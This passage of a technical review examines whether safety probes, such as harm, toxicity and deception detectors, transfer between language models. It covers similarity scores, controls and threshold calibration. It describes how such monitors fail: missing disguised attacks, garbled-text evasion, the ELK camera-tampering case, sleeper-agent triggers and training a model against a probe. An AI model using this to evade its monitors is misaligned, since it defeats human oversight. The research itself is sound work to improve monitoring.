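If four of an input's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among its ten nearest in the other, that input contributes 0.4 to the score. Changes in distance don't affect the score if every input keeps the same set of neighbours, and the arrangement of distant inputs doesn't matter.

### CKA as an average over probes

None of these formulas contains a probe, but Harvey and colleagues show that CKA is equivalent to a comparison of probes. Take a list z with one target number per input, such as 1 for harmful and −1 for harmless. For each network, find the weights w that maximise

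(1/n) zᵀX w − (b/2) |w|²

The first term rewards readings that match the targets, and the second penalises large weights. The solution is w = Xᵀz / (nb). When the labels are 1 and −1, this direction is the difference between the two class averages, which is the Δμ used in the steering experiments.

The first network's readings on the n inputs are then proportional to K_X z, and the second network's to K_Y z. Their dot product, zᵀK_X K_Y z, measures how well the two best readouts agree on this task. Its average over random targets that are uncorrelated across inputs and have equal variance is Σ K_X(i, j) K_Y(i, j), the numerator of CKA. CKA divides this by each network's agreement with itself, so it is the normalised average agreement between the two networks' best linear readouts.

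This compares two native probes, each with the best weights for its own network, rather than moving a fixed probe from one network to the other. The tasks are also arbitrary lists of numbers, so harmfulness counts no more than any random division of the inputs.

Penalizing the variance of the readings instead of the size of the weights gives the average squared canonical correlation, which counts every direction equally, however little the activations vary along it. This score needs more inputs than dimensions.

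For the Procrustes distance, Harvey and colleagues prove a bound. Let D be the average squared difference between the two networks' best readings, with both tables scaled so that their diagonals sum to 1. Then

P⁴ / r ≤ D ≤ (4P² − P⁴) / r

Here P is the Procrustes distance between the correspondingly scaled activations, and r is the effective number of dimensions in which K_X and K_Y differ, which is at least 2. A small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average disagreement. With P = 0.2, D is at most 0.08 out of a possible 2. A small average disagreement does not guarantee a small Procrustes distance if the differences are spread over many dimensions. With P = 1 and r = 100, D is at most 0.03, although the shapes differ considerably.

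These guarantees concern the average task. Harvey and colleagues also give a formula for the worst case, but if there are more inputs than dimensions, some labellings are unreadable in one of the networks, so the worst-case agreement is never above zero. They suggest that researchers could instead compute the agreement for one chosen task. That would be closer to what a probe's user needs, but it requires labels for the property.

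### Why an average can mislead about one probe

Suppose x, y and z are independent quantities with variance 1. Model A represents each input as (x, 0.1y), and model B represents it as (x, 0.1z). The models share only x, so

CKA = 1 / (1² + 0.01²) = 0.9999

A probe on A with weights (0, 10) returns y exactly. No probe on B can do better than chance, because neither x nor z carries any information about y. The best linear map from B to A copies the first coordinate and sets the second to zero. This map predicts 99 per cent of the variance in A's activations, but the probe for y gives every input the same score when applied to the map's output.

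The opposite can also happen. If model C represents each input as (0.1x, y), it contains exactly what A contains, but with the two coordinates stretched differently. A linear map undoes the stretching, and every probe on A then works perfectly on C. The table compares the scores for both pairs. The nearest-neighbour figures are rough estimates for 1,000 normally distributed inputs with ten neighbours each.

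| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (1 is a perfect match) | 0.9999 | 0.02 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | 0.14 | 1.27 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.3 | about 0.1 |
| Average squared canonical correlation | 0.5 | 1 |
| Variance in A that a linear map predicts | 99% | 100% |
| A's probe for y after the map | chance | perfect |

CKA, the Procrustes distance and mutual nearest neighbours all rank the pairs in the wrong order for reading y. The average squared canonical correlation ranks them correctly because stretching doesn't affect it. But because it is an average, losing one direction in a model with 4,096 dimensions would lower it by less than 0.001.

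Real activations can have the same imbalance. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that a few high-variance components can dominate CKA. When harmful requests are rare among the inputs, or differ from harmless ones only along a low-variance direction, one of the models could lack that difference and the score would hardly change.

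### Whether capable models converge

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network is trained on pictures and another on text. The main evidence was that similarity scores between vision and language models rose with the models' capability. If whole representations do converge, probes should become easier to move from one model to another as models improve.

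*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that much of this rise comes from the size of the models. Wide models get high scores by chance when there are few inputs. For two independent sets of pure noise with n inputs and equal variance in all d directions, CKA is about d/(n + d). With a width of 4,096 and 1,000 texts, unrelated activations would therefore score about 0.8. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but it still rises with width.

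Depth adds a second bias. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. For models with 32 and 48 layers, that is the highest of 1,536 scores, so it can be high by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one model, which pairs each activation with one from an unrelated input. They apply the same shuffle to all layers, recompute the maximum and repeat the process many times. If t is the value that only 5 per cent of the results exceed, a raw score s becomes (s − t)/(1 − t), or zero if s is below t. With t = 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

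They repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison on 1,024 picture-text pairs from Wikipedia, using 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Score | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

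The chance level for mutual nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1), or about 1 per cent here, and it doesn't depend on width. A version of CKA that compares distances only between nearby inputs showed no alignment after the correction. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how close they are or on the overall arrangement. They present this as a refinement of the hypothesis, not a refutation. However, the trend in CKA has weakened rather than vanished, with a correlation of 0.45.

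*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) replies that this comparison changes two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and uses only the identity of the neighbours, whereas CKA is global and uses numerical values. Either change could explain the difference in results.

To separate them, You and colleagues built a global score that also ignores distances. They connected all the inputs in each model with the shortest possible network of lines, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted how many lines the two trees shared. With the same data, number of model pairs and correction, the tree score also rose with capability. Across the 204 pairs, its rank correlation with mutual nearest neighbours was 0.968.

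They then gave each shared neighbour or line a weight that falls as the two models' distances for it diverge:

weight = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

D_X and D_Y are the distances in the two models after rescaling, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. The table gives the share of the original score that remained.

| Strictness | Nearest neighbours | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
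| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test necessarily lowers the scores. This one also flattened their rise with capability at both scales, which is more informative. You et al. conclude that relations between inputs converge both locally and globally, but that exact distances converge much less.

The evidence on distances is stronger than the evidence for global convergence. If no two distances are equal, a minimum spanning tree always contains the line from each input to its nearest neighbour. Each line can play this role for at most two inputs, so at least half of the tree's lines join nearest neighbours. The close correlation between the two scores is therefore partly a result of how the tree is constructed, and two trees could share many lines even if large groups of inputs are arranged quite differently. You et al. note that the tree captures only one form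 of global structure.

Both sides thus agree that neighbours match better than distances do. Differences in distance are not necessarily a problem for a fitted map, as models A and C show. Neither study shows that a map to a more capable model will be more accurate. In practice, both studies support comparing a similarity score with the score for shuffled pairs, the same control that Duan used for maps.

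### Which distinctions language models share

These studies compare vision models with language models, whereas most borrowed probes are moved between language models. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models, from older encoders and GPT-2 to Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. For each pair of models, they ranked the distances between sentences in each model and correlated the two rankings. On web text, the correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, 0.31 when they counted only the closest 20 per cent of each sentence's neighbours, and about 0.10 when they counted only the closest 0.5 per cent.

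Wu and Khosla point out that they asked a different question from Gröger and colleagues, whose finding looks like the reverse of this one. Wu and Khosla compared local and global agreement within each pair of models, while Gröger and colleagues asked which kind of agreement grows with capability. Two models can also share many neighbours and still order them differently by distance. Some of the fall is probably statistical, because close neighbours cover a narrow range of distances, where the same amount of noise lowers a correlation more.

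A probe often has to separate inputs that are close together, such as a request for an attack and a similar request for a defence. The local figure may therefore be more relevant to monitoring than the global one, although a correlation of distances combines all directions and a probe reads only one.

Wu and Khosla also tested which differences between sentences the agreement depends on. They gave the original sentences to one model and altered versions to the other. If the correlation falls, the shared geometry depends on whatever they changed.

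- Logical scope: "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" became "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel". The correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.18.
- Event roles: "The president advised the doctor" became "The doctor advised the president". The correlation hardly changed.
- Sentence structure and the order of events: the correlation hardly changed here either.

Changing the logical scope also replaces a word, which might account for part of the fall. But the effect was smallest in the first layer and grew through the middle of the network, so Wu and Khosla think vocabulary alone doesn't explain it.

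The models may still represent who advised whom. The result for event roles means only that this difference is small compared with the differences between unrelated sentences, much as y is small compared with x in model A. The same happened with fitted maps. Wu and Khosla fitted Procrustes and unrestricted linear maps on original sentences, froze them and then gave one model the altered sentences. The mapped activations matched the other model's activations for the original sentences almost as well as before, except when the logical scope had changed. A good overall fit therefore cannot show that a map preserves event roles. A probe that has to distinguish a user who threatens someone from one who is threatened would need its own test.

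The correlation also depended on the kind of text. Paraphrasing the sentences given to one model lowered it only from 0.47 to 0.44, but scrambling their words lowered it to 0.22. When both models received the same input, the correlation was highest for natural sentences and lower for lists of words (0.38) and lists of invented words (0.31). Both maps and anchors would therefore have less shared structure to rely on when attackers disguise requests as garbled text, as they sometimes do.

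### Similar geometry in different coordinates

Even a perfect similarity score would not justify moving a probe unchanged from one model to another, since rotating one model's activations leaves all three scores the same. *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how training can produce similar geometry without shared coordinates. It uses two artificial languages generated from tree-shaped grammars. Each sentence starts as one symbol at the top of the tree, which rules expand step by step until only words remain. The languages share the upper rules, which stand for meaning, but have different lower rules and different words. Expanding the same upper tree in both languages gives a sentence and its translation.

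Small transformers trained on these languages represented translations similarly in their middle layers, whether one network learned both languages or two networks each learned only one. In the theory, the middle layers hold the shared upper symbols, while the layers near the input and output handle each language's own words.

Doshi and colleagues then tested directly whether two languages shared coordinates in a network trained on both. They trained a linear probe to read a shared upper symbol from activations for the first language, and applied it unchanged to the second. The probe's accuracy on the second language depended on how often the network's training data contained mixed sentences, in which parts of one language replaced parts of the other. Without any mixed sentences, the two languages' geometry became similar but the probe did not transfer, however much data the network had seen.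 When the data did include them, the amount needed for transfer was inversely proportional to the share of mixed text, so a tenth of the mixing required ten times as many sentences.

Sentences that mix two languages can link those languages only within one network. Two separately trained models have to be linked after training, using paired activations.

Zhou and colleagues measured what one fitted rotation adds in real language models. They used nine models, each trained separately on text in a different language, and ran about 5,000 translated sentences through each pair. They fitted a map on four fifths of the sentences. For the rest, they checked whether the mapped activation's nearest neighbour, by cosine similarity, was the activation for the correct translation. The figures are averages over 36 language pairs at the last layer.

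| Map | Correct translation found | Mean squared error | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.258 | 0.713 |
| Procrustes | 88.7% | 0.689 | 0.713 |
| Linear with offset | 81.4% | 0.439 | 0.762 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 0.456 | 0.760 |

CKA is the same in the first two rows because a rotation can't change it, but retrieval rises from almost nothing to 88.7 per cent. The score suggested that a useful rotation might exist, but the rotation still had to be fitted. CKA was also well above chance. When each test used a different set of sentences, it averaged 0.68 to 0.78, depending on the texts and the method of averaging over tokens, compared with 0.15 to 0.18 for shuffled translations.

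The more flexible maps had lower errors but found fewer translations. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because a rotation preserves angles, which the retrieval test uses, while the other maps stretch the space to reduce the error. But for moving probes between Llama, Qwen and Gemma, ridge regression did about as well as Procrustes or better. The best map therefore depends on its use, and neither reconstruction error nor CKA can replace testing the map for that use.

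Zhou and colleagues tested whether one model could use a rotated activation from another, though they did not move any probes. They rotated the English model's activation for a country and inserted it into the German model while that model processed a sentence about another country's capital. This made the first country's capital more likely as the answer in 85 per cent of cases, compared with 98 per cent when the activation came from the German model itself and about 50 per cent for random activations. Unrotated English activations did worse than random ones. The rotation had been fitted on whole sentences, so it carried over to a new task and a new token position.

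A similarity score also holds only for the inputs used to compute it. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and added a training term to some of them that made individual neurons specialise in single digits. On clean pictures, the specialised networks' CKA with the ordinary ones stayed at 0.976, and accuracy stayed at about 98.5 per cent. But on heavily blurred pictures, the specialised networks were right 28 per cent of the time and the ordinary ones 32 per cent.

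### Why probes on anchors can transfer anyway

Anchored probes depend on exact angles, yet most of Bakker and Louizos's borrowed probes worked well. This seems to conflict with the finding that distances converge poorly.

Part of the answer is that the strict tests require far more precision than a probe does. You and colleagues found that 85.6 per cent of the neighbour score remained at τ = 1. If all the shared neighbours had the same mismatch, that would mean their distances differed by about 17 per cent between the models. The score at τ = 0.1 implies a mismatch of about 10 per cent on the same assumption. The score nearly vanishes at τ = 0.01 because that setting penalises even a mismatch of 1 or 2 per cent.

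A probe adds up hundreds of angles, so it can tolerate errors of this size if they are unrelated to the property it reads. Suppose each of 300 angles differs by 1 degree on average between harmful and harmless inputs, and varies by 5 degrees for other reasons. A single angle would barely separate the classes, with an AUROC of 0.56. If the variations were independent, the sum of all 300 would separate them by 300/(5 × √300), or about 3.5 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.99. In practice, anchors with similar meanings will have similar errors, so the benefit is smaller.

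Errors that are related to the property don't average out. This may be why the borrowed mathematics probe failed on GPT-OSS-20B. An overall similarity score might not reveal such a failure because it averages over all directions.

The convergence studies also compare vision models with language models, while Bakker and Louizos moved probes between language models, whose distances may match more closely. And similarity can be high enough for a probe to transfer even if it doesn't rise with capability. None of these studies measured both distances and the transfer of anchored probes on the same pairs of models, so the explanation remains untested.

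Recording only the order of the anchors, from nearest to farthest, could make the descriptions less dependent on exact distances. Wu and Khosla's results suggest this would help more with distant anchors than with close ones, because the order of distances among close neighbours correlated at only about 0.10 between models.

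## Separating the model's own content from what the map, the reference and the input supply

Similarity scores describe whole representations, but a user usually has to judge one mapped reading at a time. Suppose a toxicity probe trained on one model reaches an AUROC of 0.90 on another, through a map fitted without labels. The probe could reach this score even if the second model doesn't represent toxicity much as the first does. Toxicity might be predictable from the wording of the text alone, the map might be flexible enough to construct the signal itself, or the reading might only reproduce what the probe would read from the reference model on the same text. Each of these explanations can be tested, but most of the experiments described so far ran only some of the tests.

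### Tests for the rival explanations

If a text-only baseline matches the mapped reading, the experiment provides no evidence that the activations added anything. Most such baselines only count words or short strings, so they miss much of the meaning. A stronger test is to run the reference model on the same input and apply the fixed probe to the reference model's activations. This score doesn't depend on the studied model, so it shows how much a capable model can extract from the text alone.

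By this standard, many mapped readings are redundant. Lee and Kondor report 20 mapped readings for their five main probes on trained models. Only one had a higher AUROC than the original probe had on Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.002. Someone who only wants to know whether a text is toxic would do better to run Qwen on it. A mapped reading is useful when the question is about the studied model, such as what it is about to do.

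Bakker and Louizos's comparison of Llama models is a rare case in which the reading clearly exceeded the reference. The smallest model's probe identified correct exam answers far better on the largest model than on the smallest, and the difference must come from the larger model's activations. When the reference produces a description in words, the influence of its own concepts can be more visible. For example, Gemma's describer gave a Qwen feature for food preparation a narrower description, limited to mushrooms.

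A linear map fitted without labels is not fitted to the property, but it can still carry information about which words the input contains. Even an untrained network turns each token into a random vector, and a linear readout of these vectors can work much like a word count. Lee and Kondor's untrained-network control measures this effect. Random weights reproduced almost half of Mistral's above-chance score for harmful content, but almost none of it for sentiment.

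Duan used shuffled pairs and random maps as controls to test whether the correspondence between the two models matters. If the reading persists under these controls, it doesn't depend on which activations are paired.

Picking the best-scoring layer can also inflate the score. With 100 positive and 100 negative examples, an AUROC at chance has a standard error of about 0.04. If 32 layers had no signal and their errors were independent, the best would still score about 0.58 on average. Choosing the layer on separate data avoids this.

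### Control tasks

A probe trained on labels could also learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. ELMo's training had nothing to do with these tags, so a probe could only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

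Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe was right 97.2 per cent of the time on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network did slightly better on parts of speech, at 97.3 per cent, but reached 92.8 per cent on random tags, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Its high accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

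Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes on ELMo's second layer were 0.6 points less accurate than those on the first, but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to the design of this control task. The task gives the word "love" the same tag everywhere, although it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. A probe therefore does best by memorising words and ignoring context, unlike in a real language task. Selectivity in this form mainly measures how easily a probe can memorise words, so other shortcuts need their own controls.

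*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for position. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a written chain of reasoning will succeed, and activations from early in the chain succeed more often. The control shuffles labels only among activations at the same position, so position still helps predict the label but nothing else about the activation does. The real probes outperform these controls in all 50 cases reported for the main layers, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 on Qwen2.5-7B.

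A fixed probe is not trained on the studied model, so it cannot memorise anything from it. Control tasks matter more for maps trained on labels, because the stitching dispute showed that such maps can give the right answer for the wrong reason. A user could retrain the map on random labels. If the fixed probe then detects the random labels as well as it detected the real property, its success on the real property is no evidence that the two models represent that property alike.

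### What a pattern of scores supports

The AUROCs in this table are invented. In each case, a user has fitted a linear map without labels and applied a fixed probe. "Best control" is the highest score from an untrained network, shuffled pairs or a random map.

| Case | Mapped reading | Text-only baseline | Reference on same input | Best control | Native probe | Conclusion the scores support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
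| A | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.93 | The wording is enough to explain the score |
| B | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.93 | The score is no evidence of shared learned structure |
| C | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.93 | The studied model represents more than simple word cues, but the reference can get the answer from the text too |
| D | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.93 | The reading uses information that the studied model has and the reference's probe doesn't find |
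| E | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.93 | The property is present, but the mapped reading misses it |
| F | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.56 | No linear probe has found the property at this layer |

Telling C from D requires a run of the reference model, and telling E from F requires a native probe. GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics was an example of E. Only D shows that the reading includes something the reference could not have supplied, and a test can produce D only if the text leaves something out.

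### How much the words give away

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* shows how much a text-only comparison depends on the test set. On XSTest, where both classes share the same alarming words, the best of Tsatsos's text-only classifiers counted sequences of three to five characters and reached an AUROC of 0.728. Counting whole words gave 0.679, and prompt length alone gave 0.508. The probes on the four base models beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 and scored higher in every held-out group of prompts.

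On the independent OR-Bench prompts, the probes' lead over the text classifier shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. Both kinds of classifier had trained only on XSTest and did worse on the new prompts. The text classifier fell by 0.09, and the probes generally fell more, by 0.09 to 0.24. For Llama-3.1-8B, the uncertainty intervals of the probe and the text classifier overlapped.

At the default threshold, the probes flagged 59 to 81 per cent of toxic prompts, 29 to 42 per cent of harmless but alarming ones, and at most 3 per cent of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. Some of the false alarms may be labelling errors, because OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process. But the pattern appeared on the base models before any transfer, so moving the probes did not cause it.

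Tsatsos also cites a more negative result from Wang and colleagues (2026), whose probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and instructional phrasing. Simple word counts performed as well as the probes, and both failed on new kinds of data. A probe can therefore look more independent of the wording than it is when it is tested on a single dataset, even a carefully built one like XSTest.

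### Deception probes and the deceptive prompt

Probes for deception have a similar problem, because researchers usually produce the lies by asking for them. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) put 1,000 factual questions to four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using one system prompt that asked for honest answers and another that asked for deliberately false ones. Linear probes that read the last token of the answer separated the two conditions with AUROCs of at least 0.998.

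However, in 29 to 41 per cent of the examples labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer despite being told to lie, so the answer may not have been a lie. Kumar scored these examples separately from the verified lies.

| Model | Verified lies | Correct answers under a deceptive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The probe therefore responds to something that is present even when the model doesn't lie. Kumar thinks this is most likely the deceptive prompt itself, but does not rule out an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out. Detecting such intentions might still be useful, but it would not show whether a particular answer was false.

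The table doesn't establish Kumar's further conclusion that the probe cannot distinguish successful from failed deception. Both AUROCs measure how well the probe separates deceptive-prompt examples from honest ones, and both are at the ceiling. If honest answers scored around 0, failed lies around 5 and successful lies around 10, both AUROCs would still be 1. Comparing the scores of successful and failed lies directly would show whether the probe distinguishes them.

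The text-only baseline in this experiment can also make the model's internal signal look larger than it is. The two conditions differ only in their system prompts, and a word counter given those prompts should separate them easily. The baseline scored close to chance, between 0.48 and 0.56, so it evidently received less text than the model did. A fair baseline must receive all of the model's input.

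The probes also failed when Kumar asked the 27B model to answer in styles such as pirate speech or slang, with the average AUROC falling to 0.485. Adding four styles to the training data raised it to 0.983 on four other styles, which Kumar takes as evidence that narrow training data caused the failure. But this second experiment used a different layer, where a probe trained without the extra styles already scored 0.921, so the choice of layer may explain most of the recovery.

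Kumar did not move any probes between models, but moving a probe to another model also moves any confound in it. No map can correct a probe that detects the wrong property in the reference model. Nyoma's probes for lying, for example, may have worked across model families only because different models represent an instruction to deceive in similar ways.

### Whether the label depends on the input or the model

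A test can show that a reading reflects the studied model's own state only if the correct label depends on that state. The table sorts the main transfer tests by what their labels describe.

| What the label describes | Transfer tests | What a good reader could get from the text |
|---|---|---|
| The text itself | Duan's four properties; Tsatsos's safe and unsafe prompts; Lee and Kondor's probes; truthfulness and sentiment in *Do Probing and Steering*; Bakker and Louizos's correct options | In principle, the whole answer |
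| An instruction to the model | Nyoma's role-play and bluffing prompts | The whole answer |
| The text that the studied model wrote | Bakker and Louizos's unsafe answers | The whole answer, once the text exists |
| What the studied model will choose, or whether it will be right | Bakker and Louizos's chosen options and mathematics solutions; the hallucination probes | How hard the question is, and what most models would answer |

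A property's name can hide whether its labels describe the model or the input. Duan's "refusal-compliance" probe sounds as if it predicts what the model will do, but its labels describe only the request. The high-stakes probe uses artificial templates that pair low-stakes and high-stakes versions of the same topic. Neither set of labels changes when a fine-tuned copy of the model behaves differently.

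Anthropic's sleeper agents are an intermediate case, because only someone who knows the trigger could predict their insecure code from the text. The reference model would normally not have learned the trigger, so running that model on the same prompts would be a useful comparison.

Labels of the last kind in the table give the strongest evidence when the two models behave differently. If both models choose the correct option 95 per cent of the time, they can disagree on at most 10 per cent of questions, so a reading that copied the reference model would still look accurate overall. Scoring the reading only on questions where the models disagree would expose the copying.

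Bakker and Louizos came closest to this with probes for the option a model would choose. The probes transferred almost perfectly, even though one of the studied models was often wrong on one test and so must often have chosen differently from the more accurate models. This is good evidence that a borrowed probe can read the studied model's own state. However, the probes read the model just before it answers, so letting it answer would reveal the same thing. There is less evidence for states that the output would not soon reveal.

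### When the reference lacks the concept

A map learns from paired activations how two models represent the same input. If the studied model represents a concept that the reference lacks, the reference activations contain no counterpart for it, however many pairs are used. The mapped reading may then omit the concept or misrepresent it.

As the ridge formula showed, the converted probe is in effect trained to predict the reference probe's scores, including the mistakes in them.

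Suppose the studied model has one coordinate for harmful requests and another for disguised ones, while the reference probe detects only plain attacks. The table compares a map fitted on plain requests with one fitted on all three kinds.

| Request | Studied model's activation | Reference probe on reference model | Mapped reading, fitted on plain requests | Mapped reading, fitted on all requests |
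|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain attack | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disguised attack | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the plain requests, the second coordinate never varies, so ridge regression gives it no weight. The converted probe has weights close to (1, 0) and catches the disguised attack that the reference misses. If the fit includes disguised attacks, the best weights are (1, −1), which reproduce the reference's scores exactly, including its failure to catch the disguised attack.

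Wider coverage usually improves a map, but here it makes the map reproduce the reference's blind spot. Narrow coverage doesn't always solve the problem. If the studied model had separate coordinates for plain and disguised attacks, with no shared coordinate for harm, a map fitted on plain requests would also miss disguised attacks. To choose the right coverage, the user would need to know how the studied model represents harm, which is what the reading was supposed to reveal.

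*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) discusses a similar problem with a person in place of the reference model. It imagines an AI system that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine. The system may represent the tampering internally even though the predicted pictures do not show it.

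The aim is to train a reporter, which answers questions from the system's internal state. People can provide training answers only where they can work out the truth. On those questions, a "direct translator", which reports what the system represents, gives the same answers as a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the cameras would believe. So the training data cannot distinguish them, but their answers differ once someone tampers with the cameras. In the table, the map fitted on plain requests behaves like a direct translator, and the map fitted on all requests simulates the reference.

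The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, sees the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. It relates this to ontology identification, the problem of finding familiar concepts in a system that may categorize the world differently. The report considers several ways of building richer training data and argues that none solves the problem.

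ARC's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to require that the reporter's answers depend strongly on the system's internal state, and give a counterexample. The reporter could use the internal state as a random seed to choose among the scenarios that a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary with the state without reporting its content. Similarly, a mapped reading that changes with the studied model's activations does not necessarily report their content.

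The comparison is limited because a linear map can only combine directions that the studied model already has, so it cannot simulate a person's reasoning. But a capable model may well represent both how harmful a text is and how harmful it appears, and a linear map could pick up the apparent harm. The false alarms on OR-Bench suggest that ordinary probes already do this to some extent.

### What coverage checks and native probes can answer

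One response is to look for inputs on which the map may be unreliable. A user can measure how far each new activation lies from those in the fitting data. The user can also fit a second map in the opposite direction, as Chen and colleagues did, and check how well it rebuilds the studied model's activation from the mapped one. A large error means the map has discarded information.

Neither check needs labels, but both are indirect. Most of what a map discards is unrelated to harm, and a map can keep the relevant coordinates but weight them wrongly, as the map fitted on all requests does.

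Lee and Kondor's in-span fraction can reveal a gap in the bank of probes but not a concept missing from the reference model.

A native probe is a more direct test. If it clearly outperforms the mapped reading on labelled examples, the studied model contains information that the mapped reading misses. The examples need to include hard cases, such as disguised attacks, because the two probes may agree on everything else.

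For many properties, people can get such labels with extra effort or after a delay. A security expert can examine code that looked safe, and people may later discover that an answer was false. If people would be fooled too, the native probe learns the same error from their labels. ARC is concerned with this worst case, and neither coverage checks nor native probes resolve it.

### Whether the studied model uses what the probe reads

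Even when a mapped reading and a native probe agree, the studied model may not use the property in its computation. A close match between mapped and real activations also doesn't show that a model could use the mapped ones. Zhang and Xin (2026) tested this second point in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, using a linear map from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. With activations scaled to the same length, the map reached an R² of 0.88, and the mapped activations had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the real ones.

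They then inserted the mapped activations two thirds of the way through the larger model while it answered 396 questions that required several steps of reasoning. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right word or phrase.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Larger model alone | 8.8% |
| Its own activations, reinserted | 8.8% |
| Text from the smaller model in place of the original context | 8.3% |
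| Mapped activations added at low strength | 9.3% |
| Mapped activations replacing its own | 0.3% |
| The same, rescaled to normal length | 0.8% |
| Mapped activations from other questions | 0.6% |
| Random vectors of normal length | 0.0% |

The small gain at low strength could be due to chance. Replacing the larger model's activations with the mapped ones destroyed its performance, even though reinserting its own activations did no harm. The mapped activations were about 80 times too short, but rescaling them hardly helped. Rescaled activations from the right question gave about three correct answers, compared with about two for those from other questions, so there is no sign that the larger model used the content of the mapped activations.

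The failure to improve on the baseline is less informative than the collapse, because the larger model already had the full question and context and the smaller one had little to add. As Zhang and Xin acknowledge, the experiment covers only one pair of models, one layer and one task, on which the larger model was rarely right. A loss like the one Chen and colleagues measured in their Pythia hybrids could easily eliminate most of its few correct answers.

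Inserting whole activations is also a much harder test than probing, as is generating text from them. The result therefore shows only that a close fit between two models' activations is not enough for one model to use the other's, not that mapped readings fail.

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, shows that networks can have similar activations and still work differently. Small networks were given up to 20 symbols and had to produce the same number of responses. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence by updating a stored state, kept the count in that state. Transformers recomputed it from the earlier symbols at every step. Exchanging activations between the two types therefore transferred the behaviour poorly, although their activations were similar as measured by CKA.

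Grant also found that stitching between recurrent networks worked almost perfectly through only two dimensions, while a method designed to exchange only what each network uses needed about four. One explanation is that a stitching map can use directions that don't affect the source network's behaviour. A map for a fixed probe can do the same, since it can use any direction that helps predict the reference's activations.

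To test whether the studied model uses a property, researchers can replace its activation along one direction with the value from another input and see whether the behaviour changes as expected. If it does, that is evidence that the direction matters. A lack of change is harder to interpret, because the best direction for reading a property is often a poor one for changing it.

Even if the model doesn't use the signal that an alarm detects, the alarm can work as long as the signal correlates with the behaviour. But an update could remove an unused signal without affecting the model's performance. If developers train a model against a probe, the probe may also stop being able to read it.

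### Why a good AUROC does not fix the threshold

A mapped reading that passes all these tests still needs a threshold. Suppose harmless inputs score 0 on average and attacks score 3, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The AUROC is 0.98, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1 per cent of harmless inputs. The table shows two changes to the scores that leave the AUROC the same, with the threshold held at 2.33.

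| Scores on the studied model | AUROC | Harmless inputs flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on the reference | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| All multiplied by 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.05% | 39% |
| All raised by 1 | 0.98 | 9% | 95% |

A least-squares map with an R² of 0.5 for the probe's score should give a factor of about 0.71. The operator might welcome the drop in false alarms without realising that the monitor now misses most attacks.

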